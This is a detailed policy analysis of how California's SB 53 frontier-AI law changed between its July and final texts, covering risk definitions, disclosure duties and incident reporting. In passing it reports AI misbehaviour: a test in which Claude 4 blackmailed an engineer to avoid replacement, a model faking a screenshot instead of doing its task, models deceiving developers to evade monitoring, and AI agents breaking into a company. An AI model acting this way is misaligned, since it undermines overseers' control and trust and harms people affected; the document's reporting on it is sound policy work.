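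Suppose researchers discover early in 2027 that models like Company D's can give expert help with biological weapons. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have lowered the compute threshold by regulation by the start of 2028, as long as D counted as a well-resourced developer at the frontier. Under the final text, the department might recommend a lower threshold in its report due by 1 January 2028. If the Legislature then passed a bill in 2028, D would have its first duties in 2029, because most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

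Lawmakers do not have to wait for the department and could pass a bill in 2027, matching the Attorney General's timetable, or move faster with an urgency clause. The biggest change is that more people must agree to move the threshold. Under the July text, one elected official could have moved it, while the final text requires a majority in both houses and, ordinarily, the governor's signature. This gives companies more certainty and gives opponents of a change more chances to stop it.

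The floor amendments also moved the bill further from the Working Group's advice, at least on updating thresholds. The Working Group wanted policymakers to be able to update them and, if necessary, replace the metrics altogether. In a letter excerpted in the 3 September floor analysis, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the Attorney General's power as the way SB 53 followed that recommendation. The amendments removed that power two days later. Adam Billen of Encode AI nevertheless said the amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group report.

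Cost is an unlikely explanation for the change. In August, Assembly Appropriations Committee staff did not include writing regulations in their list of the Department of Justice's expected work. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the date by which the Attorney General could have issued the first new definition.

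## How did the definition of catastrophic risk change?

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to plan only for catastrophic risks from their models. Both the July and final texts set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the final text covers fewer kinds of disaster. It leaves out cyberattacks in which a person stays in charge, and it no longer adds up the harm from a series of separate events.

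### The two definitions side by side

In both texts, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on that scale. A company therefore has to consider what its model could plausibly do before any harm occurs. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so even an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk.

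In the July text, the harm had to involve a "dangerous capability," and a separate definition listed four of them. The final text moves that list into the definition of catastrophic risk and drops the term "dangerous capability." The table compares the July amendments, as staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed them, with the enacted text.

| Element | July text | Final text |
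|---|---|---|
| Whose model | A large developer's foundation model | A frontier developer's frontier model |
| Casualties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same |
| Damage | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same, but losses in the value of equity do not count |
| Source of the harm | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "a single incident" |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same |
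| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion, theft and possibly any "serious or violent felony," with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same |
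| Excluded risks | None | Three kinds |

Industry groups had complained that the bill's definitions overlapped. Merging them did more than address that complaint, because the July text also used "dangerous capability" on its own. A model had such a capability if it could assist in any cyberattack, even one that could never cause $1 billion in damage. The developer had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, disclose in its transparency report whether the model had reached one, and publish any assessments of dangerous capabilities arising from internal use. The privacy committee had added these duties in July; in Wiener's 8 July version, the term mattered only as part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

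The final text still requires a large frontier developer to set thresholds, but only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk." If a model could help someone do at most $100 million in damage, the developer does not have to set a threshold for that capability.

A model cannot commit a crime, so the list of crimes in both texts covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it. As an example of what lawmakers had in mind, the committee's staff cited a test described in the system card for Claude 4. Researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model responded with blackmail.

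The 8 July version named extortion and theft, with "a serious or violent felony" as a catch-all. The committee's amendments also named murder and assault, and the final text keeps the four named crimes but not the catch-all. It is uncertain whether lawmakers dropped the catch-all in July or in September. Murder is already a serious felony, so there was little reason to name it if the catch-all was staying, which suggests that the two changes were made together. Arson and kidnapping do not count in their own right under the final text. The risk of a model setting fires that destroy $1 billion worth of empty buildings would count as catastrophic only if the incident also involved something else on the list, such as the model evading its developer's control.

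The item about evading control stayed in the definition, although the Chamber of Progress had criticized it. In a letter excerpted in the 8 September floor analysis, the group called such risks "highly abstract" and warned that companies might be investigated for what a model could do rather than what it had done.

### A cyberattack with a person in charge

Suppose someone with modest technical skills gets a frontier model to write malware and find weak points in a payment network. She chooses the targets, launches the attack herself and causes $2 billion in damage through stolen money and ruined data.

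Under the July text, the risk of such an attack would count as catastrophic if it was foreseeable and the model's help contributed materially, because the model would have assisted in a cyberattack and the damage is twice the threshold. Under the final text, the risk would almost certainly not count as catastrophic, because the attacker directed everything. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the same interpretation of the new wording, summarizing the item as an "autonomous cyberattack."

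The result would be different if she had used the model's expert help to make a nerve agent that killed 60 people. She would have done all the laboratory work herself, but the final text still covers the model's help with weapons of this kind.

It is unclear why the two items differ so much. In July, the committee's staff had justified both by arguing that frontier models let people do things that used to require an expert. They wrote that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a model could now write the malware and find the vulnerabilities by itself. Google's "critical capability level" for cyberattacks covered models that significantly assist attackers. A company can now comply with SB 53 without addressing this danger, which Google was already tracking voluntarily.

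The July wording was a problem because attackers need ordinary programming as well as specialized skills, so almost any model that writes good code can "assist in a cyberattack" to some extent. But this mattered mainly for the duties about dangerous capabilities. For a risk to count as catastrophic, the model also had to contribute materially to over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, which already ruled out trivial help. Lawmakers removed assistance from the item altogether, though they could have tightened it by requiring "expert-level assistance," as the bill did for weapons.

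The new wording also affects the other crimes. Suppose a gang sets a model to extort money from hospitals, and one member checks its progress each morning. This would probably count as "limited human intervention," so the July text would cover it. Under the final text, the developer could argue that the daily check was meaningful supervision, because the definition does not require the overseer to be someone trying to prevent harm.

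If the gang gave the model a target and then left it alone, both texts would probably apply. The final text therefore covers crimes by models that need almost no help, but it does not cover many crimes by models that still need some.

### Small thefts that add up

Suppose a model steals $1.2 billion over a year, $1,000 at a time, with nobody supervising it. That is 1.2 million thefts, or about 3,300 a day.

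The July text covers the thefts fairly easily because, though each is small, together they form a scheme or course of conduct and exceed $1 billion. The final text probably does not cover them, because it requires the damage to arise from a single incident and no single theft comes near the threshold. The state could argue that the whole year was one incident, since the act does not define "incident". But lawmakers deleted the reference to a scheme or course of conduct, and courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers meant to exclude what the deleted words covered.

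The $1.2 billion in losses might fall within the definition if the model had escaped its developer's control in January and then started stealing. The state could then argue that all the losses arose from the escape, a single incident of a kind on the list. It could not make that argument if a criminal had told the model to steal, because there would have been no escape.

The change applies to casualties too. If one group used a model's expert help in 12 separate chemical attacks that each seriously injured five people, the 60 injuries would pass the threshold under the July text. Under the final text, each attack would probably be counted separately, and none would pass it. The deleted words covered harm that adds up over repeated acts, which seems especially likely with AI because software can repeat the same act cheaply and very often.

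### The new exclusions

The final text excludes three kinds of risk from the definition. A separate rule about equity applies to the whole act. Staff did not explain in the September committee analysis who had asked for each of these four provisions.

**Public information.** A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information in a model's output that is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. This is close to the Working Group's idea of marginal risk. If a chemistry textbook already contains a recipe, the developer does not have to treat its model's ability to repeat the recipe as a catastrophic risk. The other source cannot be a foundation model. Otherwise, one company's careless release would let other companies discount the same risk in their own models.

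The hard cases concern how much a model adds by combining public facts. Staff described an MIT exercise in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without special training make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to produce them, and named DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Much of this information may have been available in scattered papers and websites. In July, staff distinguished a search engine, which can point someone to such information, from a model that can synthesize it and guide the person through the work. On that reasoning, tailored instructions are not "substantially similar" to their scattered sources. But the act does not make this explicit, and a developer could read the exclusion more broadly.

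**Federal activity.** The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Without this exclusion, a developer that supplied a model to the armed forces might have had to treat the model's lawful use in military operations as a catastrophic risk, because such operations can kill more than 50 people. The definition has no similar exclusion for state or foreign governments.

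The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This probably changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

**Equity.** Losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, do not count toward the $1 billion. The July text defined property to include intangible property, which could easily be read to include shares. A fairly minor security breach can cut a large company's market value by more than $1 billion, so this exemption keeps the threshold tied to more direct losses. The exemption doesn't affect the two cases above, where the losses were money and data.

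### When did 100 casualties become 50?

The privacy committee's amendments lowered the casualty figure in July, although the San Francisco Public Press reported that the change came on 5 September. The lower figure widened the bill to cover disasters with between 51 and 100 casualties. The September date would suggest that the bill's supporters won this change in return for the cuts made that day. The September amendments changed neither the casualty figure nor the $1 billion figure, which was already in the 8 July version.

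The casualty figure may have changed because Bauer-Kahan, whose committee made the amendment, thought it was too high. The Public Press quotes her questioning Wiener at a hearing: "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the paper, "We had to pick a number." Neither figure seems to be based on a calculation.

The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it, as would one with 60 serious injuries and no deaths. Staff often shortened this to "more than 50 deaths," which makes the threshold sound higher than it is.

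### Why so much depends on the definition

Most of the act's other duties use the term "catastrophic risk," so narrowing the definition narrowed them too. The definition limits what a large frontier developer's framework must cover and which risk assessments the company must summarize for the public and for OES. It also helps determine which critical safety incidents developers must report and which dangers whistleblowers can disclose.

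Under the final text, a large frontier developer does not have to test whether its model could help a person carry out a cyberattack like the $2 billion one, take precautions against such an attack, or mention the danger when releasing the model. An employee who warned the Attorney General about that danger alone would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, so they would need another ground for protection, such as a violation of the act.

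Companies can still address assisted cyberattacks voluntarily, and some already did. But it is unclear whether the state could enforce their promises. A large frontier developer must comply with its framework, but the definition of a framework mentions only protocols for catastrophic risks. If a company broke a published promise about assisted cyberattacks, it could argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, even if it appeared in the same document.

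A few duties do not depend on the definition. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, however harmless, and must report any loss of control that kills or injures even one person.

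## What must developers publish under the final text?

Under the final text, a large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its general plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish a short transparency report. The July text required every large developer to publish both documents, with much more in them. Many of the details lawmakers cut, such as how long outside testers had with a model or why the company decided to release it, would have helped outsiders judge the company's claims.

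In their September analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described most of these cuts only as "simplifying disclosure requirements," in the middle of a longer item, so the cuts are easy to miss there.

### From protocol to framework

The July text called the plan a safety and security protocol. The new name made little difference by itself, because both texts define the plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." But the amount the company has to disclose did change. Under the July amendments, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed them, a large developer had to describe ten subjects "in specific detail." According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the enacted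 text also lists ten subjects but requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one.

Suppose a company tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The July text would have required it to describe those tests and the result that would worry it. Under the final text, the company might write only that its experts test each model before release and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. A critic could reply that this is only a statement of intent, while the definition still calls for "protocols." The act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so that may depend on what the Attorney General is willing to challenge in court. But a company that prefers to be vague has a better argument under the final text than it would have had under the July text.

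The table compares the two lists.

| Subject | July protocol | Final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Procedures for assessing catastrophic risk, including from malfunctions, misuse and loss of control | No separate item |
| Capability thresholds | The thresholds, and how the company will tell whether a model has reached them | Defining and assessing thresholds |
| Response to a threshold | The actions the company will take at each one | Applying mitigations based on the results of assessments |
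| Mitigations | What they are, and how the company assesses whether they work | Reviewing whether they are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments | Not mentioned |
| Outside assessors | How, and how much, the company will use them | Using them |
| Cybersecurity | The company's practices, and how it protects unreleased model weights | Practices that protect unreleased model weights |
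| Critical safety incidents | Monitoring, response, whom the company will notify and when, and whether it can shut its models down | Identifying and responding to incidents |
| Internal use | Tests for catastrophic risk, and a schedule for publishing the results | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk |
| Standards | Not mentioned | Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices |
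| Internal governance | Not mentioned | Making sure the company carries out its own processes |
| Yearly review | Not required | Required |

The July text clearly required companies to publish their capability thresholds, but a company could read the final wording as requiring it to publish only its method for setting them. Outside experts can't check a company's results against thresholds it hasn't published.

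The July text also required the company to state in advance what it would do when a model reached each threshold. Some companies already did this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes an Anthropic policy that paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards." Under the final text, a company must describe how it bases its mitigations on its test results, but it can wait for those results before choosing the mitigations. This lets it adapt to an unexpected result, but also makes it easier to settle for a weaker precaution when a launch is near.

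A company could have complied with the reproducibility item even by stating that outsiders could not reproduce any of its assessments. Readers would still have learned how far they had to take the company's word. Developers may have had a reasonable objection to publishing the tests themselves, since a full set of biological weapons tests could help an attacker or make it easier to train a model to pass them. But the July text already let companies redact details for public safety, and admitting that outsiders could not repeat a test would not have revealed its contents.

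The deletion of the shutdown disclosure is harder to explain on practical grounds. A company could have stated in one sentence whether it could shut a model down, probably without revealing a trade secret. Companies may have seen the disclosure as a step toward the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, but staff gave no reason for deleting it. A company can still mention shutdown when it describes how it responds to incidents.

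The final text's item on incidents is broader than the July version in one respect, because it is no longer limited to models that the developer controls. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download must therefore also describe how it would identify and respond to incidents involving that model, including copies it cannot recall.

### What the framework gained

The final text makes modest additions. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate," but it does not have to publish the review. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, as the July text also required.

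The new items on governance and updating mostly matched what leading companies were already doing. METR found that 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had safety policies with provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. The new items would mainly affect a new competitor that had no such policy or an established company that wanted to abandon its own.

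The item on standards requires a company to describe how it approaches incorporating standards, but not to meet any particular one, so a company could describe a very selective approach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should go further and let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. The group preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed, because it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. This criticism also applies to the July text of SB 53, because neither version of the bill required a company's precautions to be reasonable.

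The July amendments required a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its protocol. The final text adds "comply with" to what a large frontier developer must do with its framework, and the state can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework. The change probably came before the floor amendments, because the California Legislature's 3 September floor analysis already used the new phrase but still called the plan a safety and security protocol. Bauer-Kahan had said in July that companies would have to follow their protocols, so the words may only have made an existing duty clearer. But they prevent a company from arguing that it had "implemented" a plan by setting it up and was then free to depart from it.

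The new phrase puts more emphasis on companies keeping their promises, but it has less effect because the looser requirements on content let them make vaguer ones. If a company promises outside testers at least four weeks with each new model, anyone who learns that they got two can see that it broke the promise. It is harder to say what would breach a promise to "seek appropriate outside input."

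### What a transparency report must contain

A company owes a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, but giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Sending a model to an outside tester therefore does not trigger a report, and a model that never leaves the company never gets one. (July would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, which now go to OES as confidential summaries.)

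To see what changed, suppose Company C, the developer with $2 billion in revenue from the earlier comparison, is releasing a new frontier model. C's tests show that the model has reached the company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons. C adds safeguards and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also hires an outside laboratory, which gets five days with the model under a contract that lets C block publication of the findings.

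| Question about the release | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What did C's tests find? | The results, and why the evidence supports them | A summary |
| Had the model reached a threshold? | Yes or no, and what C did about it | No separate item |
| How long did the outside laboratory have? | C must disclose it | C may leave it out |
| Was the laboratory independent? | C must disclose it | C may leave it out |
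| Could C stop it from publishing? | C must disclose it | C may leave it out |
| Why did C release the model? | Its reasons, how it decided, and the limits of its assessments | C may leave it out |

To comply with the final text, C might write that it assessed the model for biological risk with an outside laboratory's help, found that the model had reached C's threshold, and added the safeguards its framework required. This could meet all of the act's requirements on the subject without telling readers that the laboratory had only five days, or that C could have suppressed the laboratory's findings.

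C would probably still have to disclose that the model had reached the threshold, although the final text does not list this separately. C must summarize the results of its assessments, and the main result of testing a model against a threshold is whether the model reached it. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the final text stated that reports would cover whether a model had attained any risk thresholds. That was roughly right, though the wording seems to come from a description of the earlier text.

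The terms of outside testing matter because testers depend on developers for access. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had pointed to barriers evaluators face in getting access to models. The Working Group distinguished a developer's contractors from third parties without commercial ties, whose assessments it thought more trustworthy. The July text would have let readers see which kind of test a company was describing. The final text requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," which a company could satisfy by naming the subjects the evaluators tested.

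The amendments also moved the bill away from the Working Group's advice by removing the requirement that developers publish their reasons for releasing a model. The Working Group had wanted transparency about safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, because they show how developers justify their decisions. Under the final text, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Readers can learn from this how the developer generally makes such decisions, but not why it thought a particular model was safe enough.

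Writing out the reasons for every release takes companies time and gives opponents material for a lawsuit if something goes wrong. The July text reduced the work by letting a company reuse an earlier answer if its reasons had not materially changed, but it did not address the concern about lawsuits.

Only some of these deletions reversed the privacy committee's changes. The requirement for "specific detail," the item on reproducibility and the terms of testers' access were already in the version that Wiener brought to the committee. The final text therefore requires less detail from the largest companies than his July draft did.

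### The short report and the system card

Every frontier developer's transparency report must contain seven basic facts:

- the address of its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it can produce
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A smaller frontier developer has to report only these seven items, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. A company with $300 million in revenue could release a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, publish these facts, and comply with the reporting rule. The information would still be useful to customers, and the July text did not require any of it. But a company would put most of it on a product page anyway, so this part of the act adds little to what the public knows about the risks.

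The final text lets a developer publish the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Companies that already published cards could add whatever was missing instead of writing a second document. Publishing a card "can fulfill these obligations," according to the law firm ZwillGen, but only if the card includes the required information. A large frontier developer that released a card with programming scores but nothing about catastrophic risk would not comply.

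The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. It is unclear whether a summary under the final text would have to mention a near miss, like the one on biological risk in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. Readers would have been more likely to learn about one under the July text, because it required developers to publish and explain the results themselves.

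Lawmakers rewrote the bill's findings at the same time. According to the July findings, companies' internal research could create "a significant information asymmetry" between insiders and the public. The final findings use milder language about the same research, stating that access to information about AI capabilities would benefit public trust. But lawmakers also added a finding that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary.

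The operative provisions only partly match that finding. They make reporting mandatory and standardize the seven basic facts, but they don't standardize the risk information, because each company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides how long its summaries are. Two companies could both comply and still publish cards as uneven as those the committee's staff complained about in July.

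### Redactions

The rule on redactions is almost the same in both texts. A developer may remove passages from its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. C might black out a paragraph of its report and note that the paragraph contained laboratory methods that could help an attacker.

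The rule does not give any state agency the power to inspect what a company has removed, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. The loss of the independent audits also matters here, because the July text would have required companies to give auditors all the information they needed to check compliance. An auditor could then have noticed if a company was calling something a trade secret merely because it was embarrassing.

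The Attorney General might still obtain the original as evidence in a lawsuit, and it should still exist under the five-year rule. But the office would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was improper. The published explanation is unlikely to provide one, since the company writes it. An employee who had seen the full document would be a more likely source.

Lawmakers did not change the redaction rule, but their other changes made it less important. Under the July text, a company that wanted to withhold part of its test results had to redact them, leaving a visible gap and an explanation. Under the final text, it can often leave the same material out of a summary. Nobody outside the company can see the omission, and the rule does not require the company to explain it or keep the longer version.

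### False and misleading statements

Both texts prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This covers anything a developer states, including in an interview or blog post, not only in the documents it must publish. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The July text had a similar rule, which the privacy committee had added, about protocols.

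The final text exempts a statement if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A company must meet both conditions. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot give expert help with biological weapons, and researchers later show that it can. If the company had tested the model carefully and the evidence supported its claim, the exemption would apply. If its executives sincerely believed the claim but had never had it tested, they might have acted in good faith, but the statement would probably not have been reasonable. If they had seen test results that contradicted the claim, the exemption would not apply.

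Under the July text, C could have broken the law even if it had tested the model carefully. The ban did not mention a company's state of mind, and the lowest penalty tier covered unknowing violations. That would have been harsh, because even a competent test can miss some of a model's capabilities. It might also have led companies to say as little as possible about risk, which would have defeated the purpose of a transparency law.

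The exemption makes the ban harder to enforce. Whether a statement is reasonable depends partly on what careful companies normally do, and commenters had told the Working Group that AI evaluation had no settled standards. A company accused of misleading the public could therefore argue that its weak tests were as good as anyone else's. The act also does not specify whether the company must prove its statement was reasonable or the state must prove it was not.

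The narrower definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. If C falsely claimed that its model could not help a criminal attack a payment network, the state would struggle to use SB 53 against it, because a cyberattack that a person directs no longer counts as a catastrophic risk. Other laws, such as those against false advertising, might still apply.

The ban replaces some of the protection that the deleted disclosures would have given. If C claimed "extensive independent testing" after giving the laboratory five days and keeping a veto over its findings, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading. C could avoid the problem by writing only that an outside laboratory had tested the model, which would be true, and it would not have to mention the five days or the veto.

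## What must developers report to the state?

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The September amendments kept the July deadlines but shortened the list of incidents, and most incidents on the list now count only after someone has been hurt. The amendments also made the internal-use assessments confidential, whereas the July text would have required companies to publish them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into another company. A state official said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

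### The two lists

The table compares the amendments printed in the California Legislature's July committee analysis with the enacted text.

| Kind of incident | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration or theft of model weights | Any that is unauthorized | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Same words, but a narrower definition of the risk |
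| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Any case outside a test designed to elicit this behavior | Same, but only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds | The first time it happens | Not mentioned |

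California legislative staff described the change in their September committee analysis as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." This description is accurate for model weights and loss of control, but it does not cover the new condition on deception. Staff also did not mention that developers would no longer have to report reaching a threshold.

The amendments removed property damage from the item on loss of control, which leaves a wide gap in what developers must report. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped a shipping company's records, causing $300 million in damage but no injuries, the developer would have had to report it under the July text but not under the final one. Property damage alone now counts only as part of a catastrophe, for which the threshold is $1 billion.

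The act's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident separately, and its definition still includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. As a result, an employee can be responsible for managing a risk that the company would not have to report if it occurred. Lawmakers may have meant the two definitions to differ, or they may have edited one and overlooked the other.

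Deception is the only remaining item that does not require harm. The developer must judge whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and will usually be the only one that knows what happened. There is a good argument for some such condition, because models deceive people in small ways fairly often. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case recorded by METR in which a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such trick aimed at a company's monitoring counted, the state might receive many reports about trivial events.

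The privacy committee had added the item on thresholds in July. It would have required developers to tell the state about a dangerous new capability within 15 days of discovering it, even if they never released the model. Lawmakers deleted the item, although the bill's new findings said incident reporting would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. Companies could reasonably object that reaching a threshold is an expected result of progress, not an accident, and the duty might have tempted them to set their thresholds higher. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said an upcoming model, Astra, hit a critical safety threshold. Under the final text, reaching a threshold is not in itself a reportable incident.

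### Stolen weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. Thomas Woodside, a machine-learning expert at the Secure AI Project, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model would probably still have some safeguards, but that a thief with full control of it "can train those away."

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilization, wanted developers to report model thefts before anyone was hurt. She called theft "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. A prompt report would give the authorities a chance to look for the thief or warn likely targets. The final text requires a report only after someone has been hurt, when it may be too late to do either.

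A developer may not be able to tell when its duty to report a stolen model begins. The theft has to "result in" death or injury, and the developer cannot monitor the computers the stolen model runs on. If criminals used the model in an attack a year later, investigators might never connect the attack to the theft.

The strongest reply is that the July wording was too broad. It covered any unauthorized access to the weights of any of a large developer's foundation models, so an engineer who opened an old, harmless model's files without permission would have caused a critical safety incident. The Public Press described the wording as covering intrusions that could lead to safety risks, but the text contained no such limit. None of the negotiators has publicly given this breadth as the reason for the change. An OES spokesperson made a similar argument a year later, telling Mission Local, a San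 Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

That is a reason to leave out minor intrusions, but it does not explain why a developer need not report that someone copied its most powerful model. Lawmakers had already limited the item to frontier models, and they could also have limited it to actual theft or to unreleased weights. Reporting would have been a small burden on companies, since a report is short and exempt from California's public records law.

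Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report thefts and losses of control even when they cause no harm. They point out that the government will usually hear about a mass-casualty disaster anyway, so a reporting law is most useful for what happens beforehand. The Working Group had made a similar case, citing other industries in which governments learn from "near misses" as well as accidents.

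### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

Both the July and final texts give a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The July text also required this warning "as soon as practicable" within that limit, but the final text dropped that requirement.

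The shorter list of incidents weakened the 24-hour rule more than the change in wording did, because the rule applies only to critical safety incidents. In both July and September, committee staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. Under the July text, a model that had given such help would probably have reached one of its developer's thresholds. If this was the first time the threshold had been reached, it counted as an incident, and the developer would have had 24 hours to warn the authorities.

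The final text of SB 53 probably does not require a developer to report the staff's example before the weapon hurts anyone, although staff thought it did. None of the reportable items seems to cover it, because harm from a catastrophic risk has not yet occurred, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has not escaped or deceived its developer. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

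The 24-hour rule also cannot help the first person hurt by a model whose weights were stolen, because there is no incident to report until that injury occurs. It could still help if more people were in danger afterwards.

### What OES does with a report

The July text would have required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General. Committee staff wondered in July whether that office could respond quickly to an imminent threat, and they addressed the concern by adding the 24-hour warning to law enforcement. The September amendments required developers to send the reports to OES instead.

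SB 53 required OES to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report incidents. The agency's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for confidential reports. Large frontier developers use the same portal to submit their internal-use summaries.

An incident report has to include only a few things:

- the date of the incident
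- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model, which the September amendments added

A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but need not. Arnold and Llerena list questions a state would want answered after a serious incident, such as how the company detected it, how long that took, and whether there were earlier warning signs. The act does not require developers to answer these questions in their reports or give OES the power to investigate. The July text did not give the Attorney General a special power to investigate incidents either, but the Attorney General can sue and could have sought evidence in a lawsuit.

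Under the final text, OES receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to file one. OES may, but need not, pass reports on to state agencies, the governor, the Legislature or the federal government. Before sharing them, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, which the July text did not require. If the two offices do not communicate, the Attorney General might not learn that a report was late or incomplete.

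OES's page gives no figures on the reports it has received, so it is not yet possible to tell how well the system works. OES must produce its first anonymized summary of incidents from 1 January 2027, the same date the July text had set for the Attorney General. A separate report from the Attorney General will cover whistleblowers. Mission Local reported that Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A lack of reports would not show whether a company was complying, since it might have had no reportable incidents or might have failed to report one.

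### When a federal rule can replace the state's

The September amendments also added a way for developers to meet the incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard. It works like this:

1. OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must have standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
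2. A developer tells OES that it intends to comply by following that document.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's section on incident reporting. If it falls short, it has violated SB 53.
4. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, OES must revoke the designation.

The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. A developer could therefore send all its incident reports to the federal government and none to OES. The state could still enforce the duty, but it might have more trouble noticing a breach.

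Following federal guidance is normally voluntary, but under this rule, a developer that chose to rely on a federal guidance document would violate California law if it did not follow it.

The rule replaces only the duties in the act's section on incidents, which are the 15-day report and the 24-hour warning. Large frontier developers would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports, and to send OES their internal-use summaries, which a different section requires. Every frontier developer would still have to respect the whistleblower protections. OpenAI had asked for much more in a letter to Newsom, which, according to the San Francisco Public Press, proposed that the state treat companies complying with federal or international frameworks as complying with its own rules generally.

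Staff suggested in September that the provision might be a first step toward a national standard on incident reporting. That can happen only if a suitable federal document exists and OES chooses to designate it. A year after Newsom signed SB 53, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, although a narrower federal rule on incidents could also qualify.

### Models used only inside the company

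Developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, for example to write code or run experiments. Committee staff wrote in both July and September that the most serious risks might emerge at this stage. A transparency report, due only at deployment, would come too late to reveal them.

The two texts handle these models quite differently:

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
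| What the company discloses | Its assessments | Summaries of its assessments |
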